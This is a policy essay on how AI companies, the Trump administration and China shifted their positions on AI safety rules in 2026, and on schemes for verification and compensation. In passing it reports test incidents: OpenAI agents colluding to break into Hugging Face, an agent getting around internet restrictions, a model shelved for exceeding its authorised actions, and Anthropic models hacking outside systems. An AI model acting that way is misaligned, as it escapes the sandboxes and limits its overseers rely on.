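Axios (2025) reported that by March 2025 the top AI companies had moved from asking for regulation to talking about growth and beating China. That August, OpenAI (2025) urged Governor Newsom to align California's rules with national standards and warned that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety. OpenAI gave up little by preferring federal rules, because Congress was unlikely to act soon.

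On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2026). *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted independent assessments, incident reports and alignment tests before a model's release. OpenAI also backed four California bills, including some it had not endorsed before. It had lobbied against some of the four, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. OpenAI said it had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

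Two months earlier, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

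The attack can't have started OpenAI's change of position, because that change was already under way. By late May the company had endorsed mandatory outside audits in Illinois, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. It also published a blueprint that would require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most capable models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised what appears to be the same blueprint for leaving "severe risk" undefined and for having the federal body develop its tests together with the companies it would be testing.

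Politico's article suggests a reason for the earlier change. Congress was deadlocked, so Lehane began lobbying state by state for rules that could become a national standard, an approach he calls "reverse federalism". A company that can't stop states from regulating it has good reason to help write their rules. The attack probably made OpenAI ask for more, and sooner.

OpenAI hasn't supported audits everywhere. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September Alex Bores, the New York legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Bores isn't neutral, since a super PAC that OpenAI's president helped fund had just spent $8 million against him.

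### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI also paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until the 28th, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because in tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

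Shelving a model is better evidence of OpenAI's concern than a blog post, because the company gave up the sales. But a company that cared only about profit might have shelved it too, because a model that exceeds its authority is a bad product, and customers might sue if it broke into somebody else's computers.

The pauses don't seem to have hurt suppliers. Nvidia's data-centre sales grew by about $18 billion in the quarter that included both pauses. A laboratory that stops training for a few weeks can use its chips to serve customers, and if OpenAI's contracts resemble Anthropic's, it has to pay for the chips anyway.

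### Brockman's second $25 million

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposes strict AI rules. They gave half, then backed out of the rest in September. The $25 million they withheld equals nearly half of what the group is known to have spent on the 2026 elections.

Employees seem to have changed Brockman's mind. In leaked messages, engineers and researchers warned that the donations hurt OpenAI's reputation and could drive people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ* (2026), which cites Semafor. Representative Greg Casar credited progressive politicians who had attacked the super PAC. But Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* reports that Brockman wrote to staff that it had become "so much of a distraction for people here", which sounds more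 like trouble inside the company. Both explanations could be right, since the politicians' attacks may have embarrassed the employees.

Frontier researchers have unusual power over their employers because they are hard to replace and a rival would gladly hire them. In this case they used that power to stop a donation, which saved Brockman money. Persuading OpenAI to give up revenue would be harder, especially if the employees owned shares.

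The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders also fund the super PAC, and the firm invests in OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). One of OpenAI's investors was therefore paying to elect opponents of restrictive AI rules while OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules.

### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Less than seven months later, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

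In February Anthropic decided that it shouldn't have to stop while its rivals carried on, and in September it asked for a rule that would bind them too. These positions are more consistent than they look, but both changes would also suit a company that wanted to protect its revenue.

On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, although he thought the company was trying its best. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the fourth case of one of its models hacking outside systems during testing, and OpenAI asked for mandatory rules. Any of these events could have influenced Amodei, but Anthropic had been discussing a coordinated pause since June.

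Anthropic's written pledge to pause was evidently a poor guide to what it would do, since the company still paused some work after it stopped promising to. In August it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted some cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It later delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

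Meta has changed its language more than its policy. In mid-September Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and said Meta had delayed a model on its own initiative, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). VOA reports that on 22 November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are, and asked researchers to leave the "default path". Wang had already warned about losing control of AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote before joining Meta.

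### Trump and guardrails

In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican legislator's AI safety bill. The bill, which died in the state Senate, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

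Trump still opposed new rules after the Hugging Face attack. In September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", as Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports. Later that month he told Time magazine that the Justice Department was his guardrail. He said he saw no need to destroy the industry and added that "we're making a lot of money" with it, according to Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026).

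The president gave income as a reason for refusing to slow down, while his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, cited fear of a rival, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The two main explanations for racing therefore both come from the same administration.

In mid-October the government's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) told laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This duty resembles one in the Utah bill, so the White House may have objected to a state imposing the duty rather than to the duty itself.

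Trump's language on AI rules softened after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections. The weekend after the vote, he told CBS that he didn't "mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them. He also said that he didn't want rules to put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He didn't specify which guardrails he would accept, and less than two weeks later, in China, he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI. The election probably explains the softer remark, but he hasn't made any concessions yet.

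### Talks with China

Beijing has agreed to talks about AI but not to a slowdown. Chinese state media had already mocked Amodei's plan when Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September. At that meeting, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They used nearly identical words to announce an exchange of views on risks and benefits (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

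Neither the United States nor China has explained what counts as an incident or what it would tell the other through the incident channel, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same problem in the blueprint. American companies and officials still have no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring reports. Two rival governments will probably find it harder to agree on one.

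In November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The White House seems unlikely to go much further. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

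Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control and did not mention limits on military systems. In 2024 Xi had agreed with Joe Biden that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If China shares Bessent's account, the new understanding is broader.

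Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI is vague about whether a commander must approve every strike or only the whole operation. Armies would buy the same chips in either case. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

At a meeting with American officials on 3 December, the companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord remains voluntary, but anyone can now see whether a company misses a deadline.

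### Words and costs

The table separates the changes that cost somebody money from those that mostly changed what people said.

| Change | Cost to those who made it | Cost to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI asks for mandatory rules | Little unless Congress acts | None |
| OpenAI pauses training and shelves a model | Weeks of progress and the model's sales | Probably little |
| Anthropic pauses some training | Weeks of progress | Probably little |
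| Companies sign the accord | Auditors' fees, perhaps delays | None |
| US and China open an incident channel | Perhaps embarrassment | None |
| Trump and Xi agree on human control of military decisions | Perhaps slower decisions in war | None |
| US restricts Chinese companies' remote use of chips | Worse relations with China | Up to $62 billion of Nvidia's sales next year, by one forecast |

Only the last change, which tightened export controls, might cost a supplier much, and it isn't safety coordination. It came during the scandal over Jensen Huang, and Nvidia disputes that it will reduce total revenue. But the rule shows that the government will risk a chipmaker's income when it thinks national security is at stake, even under a president who wants the industry to grow.

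### Which pressures worked?

Between July and September, companies disclosed new incidents every few weeks, so almost any announcement would have come soon after one. Comparing how people responded to the same incidents is more useful than looking at timing. Trump called the danger a hoax in the same month that OpenAI asked for mandatory rules. Incidents may change the minds of people who are responsible for them or already worry about AI, but they weren't enough to change Trump's.

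Voters had more influence on politicians. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

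Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sought stricter AI rules after the election than she had before it. In July she and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She also wanted audits of AI that improves itself. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan may have wanted a stricter bill all along and proposed it then because she needed Republican votes less after the election.

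Investors pushed the other way. The fall in technology shares after the midterms took 5.5 percent off the Nasdaq in a day, according to Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*. The fall didn't stop Trump from sounding more open to guardrails a few days later, but it may still make him reluctant to sign a law.

Liability has had little visible effect so far. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft in September would have given AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions) and let the federal government block unsafe models. If such a duty became law, insurers might charge more to cover a company that skipped audits, which would give companies a financial reason to be careful. But insurers limit how much they will pay out, so a company's premium wouldn't reflect the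 full cost of a catastrophe. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave insurance as its reason for wanting new rules.

Companies changed their position most easily when their rivals accepted the same rule. Within hours of Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators, Altman matched it, and six companies signed the accord together. But these measures required little sacrifice. Amodei says he wants a limit that requires significant sacrifice and that all rivals would accept, but nobody has yet offered the laboratories one.

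### Limits that spare sales to users

An agreement could limit the training of new models and leave companies free to sell the ones they have. The FRONTIER Act already applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations. A treaty could set a similar threshold and ban training above it. Suppliers would keep their income from serving users, which in the earlier worked example reduced the loss from three fifths of profit to one fifth.

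Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest that the United States and China verify their commitments by tracking the use of computing power. They think Trump's taste for deals could make an agreement possible. The incident channel is partial evidence for their view, but it includes no verification.

A fixed cap on computing would become weaker over time. Brundage and Werner note that export controls pushed Chinese researchers to do more with fewer chips. If developers halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a cap of 10^26 operations would allow a model that needs 8 × 10^26 today. Negotiators could lower the cap each year, but then suppliers would lose more of their business.

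A laboratory can also use a finished model to do AI research. If the agreement exempted every use of finished models, this research could continue and make the next model easier to train. The agreement could exempt only sales to outside customers, but inspectors would then need to know what each laboratory was running on its own chips.

### Paying chipmakers to verify

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check developers' training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep records of each run. Inspectors would pick some chips and check their snapshots against the records.

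Inspectors wouldn't have to check many chips. If a secret training run used 2 percent of a country's chips, inspectors who checked 150 of the country's chips at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one used in the run. This works only if the inspectors have a complete list of chips and nobody can fake the snapshots.

Governments could pay chipmakers to do much of this work. Nvidia has started to do something similar without a treaty. Before Huang testified to Congress, the company announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips were.

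The fees might make Nvidia more cooperative, but they would be far too small to replace its lost sales. In the earlier invented example, Nvidia lost $18 billion of sales a quarter under a limit on training, or $13.5 billion after the cost of making the chips. If 10 million chips needed monitoring, Nvidia would have to earn $1,350 per chip every quarter to make up for that, or $54 billion a year. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites around the world for well under $1 billion a year.

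Trust would be a bigger problem than money. Beijing has already cited security concerns about Nvidia's chips, so it is very unlikely to accept an American company's reports from inside Chinese data centres. American lawmakers might not trust Nvidia either after its denials about smuggling. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with nuclear tests, and in 1988 they ran a Joint Verification Experiment in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. Brundage and Werner recommend that experiment as a model for AI. The United States and China could test inspection methods on one data centre in each country, which would cost suppliers almost nothing.

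### Compensation

American lawmakers have already considered compensating companies by protecting them from state laws. The September Senate draft combined its duty of care with a provision overriding state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on the group's assumptions.

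Opponents of that bargain say it gives up protections people already have. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws. Trahan's revision would also remove much of the industry's gain. Relief from state laws would mainly benefit laboratories, which have to follow them, whereas a limit on training would hurt chipmakers most.

Another approach is to make winning less valuable. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. Suppose two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100 and both promise to give away 40 if they win. They are then competing for 60, so each spends 15 instead of 25, and the supplier's profit falls from 30 to 18. But each laboratory's profit also falls, from 25 to 15, so neither has a financial reason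 to make the promise.

They would be more willing to sign if they split the 40 equally between themselves. Each would then net 35, but the supplier would still lose 12 and the public would get nothing. A court might also see the arrangement as rivals agreeing not to compete.

### Penalties for outsiders

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, suggests penalizing countries that don't join an international agreement on AI. An international body would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and would refuse to sell those countries chips. Like the trade limits in the chemical treaties, this would give exporters a reason to want their government to join.

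AI would be harder to police at the border than CFCs, because almost any product could involve some AI and a customs officer couldn't tell which ones did. Refusing to sell chips would be simpler, but chipmakers would lose customers whenever a large country stayed out of the agreement.

The threat is already weak against China, since Beijing has been holding its companies back from buying the H200. Congress may weaken it further. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and lawmakers from both parties want to attach chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. A permanent ban would apply whether or not China signed a safety agreement, so it would give Beijing no reason to sign one.
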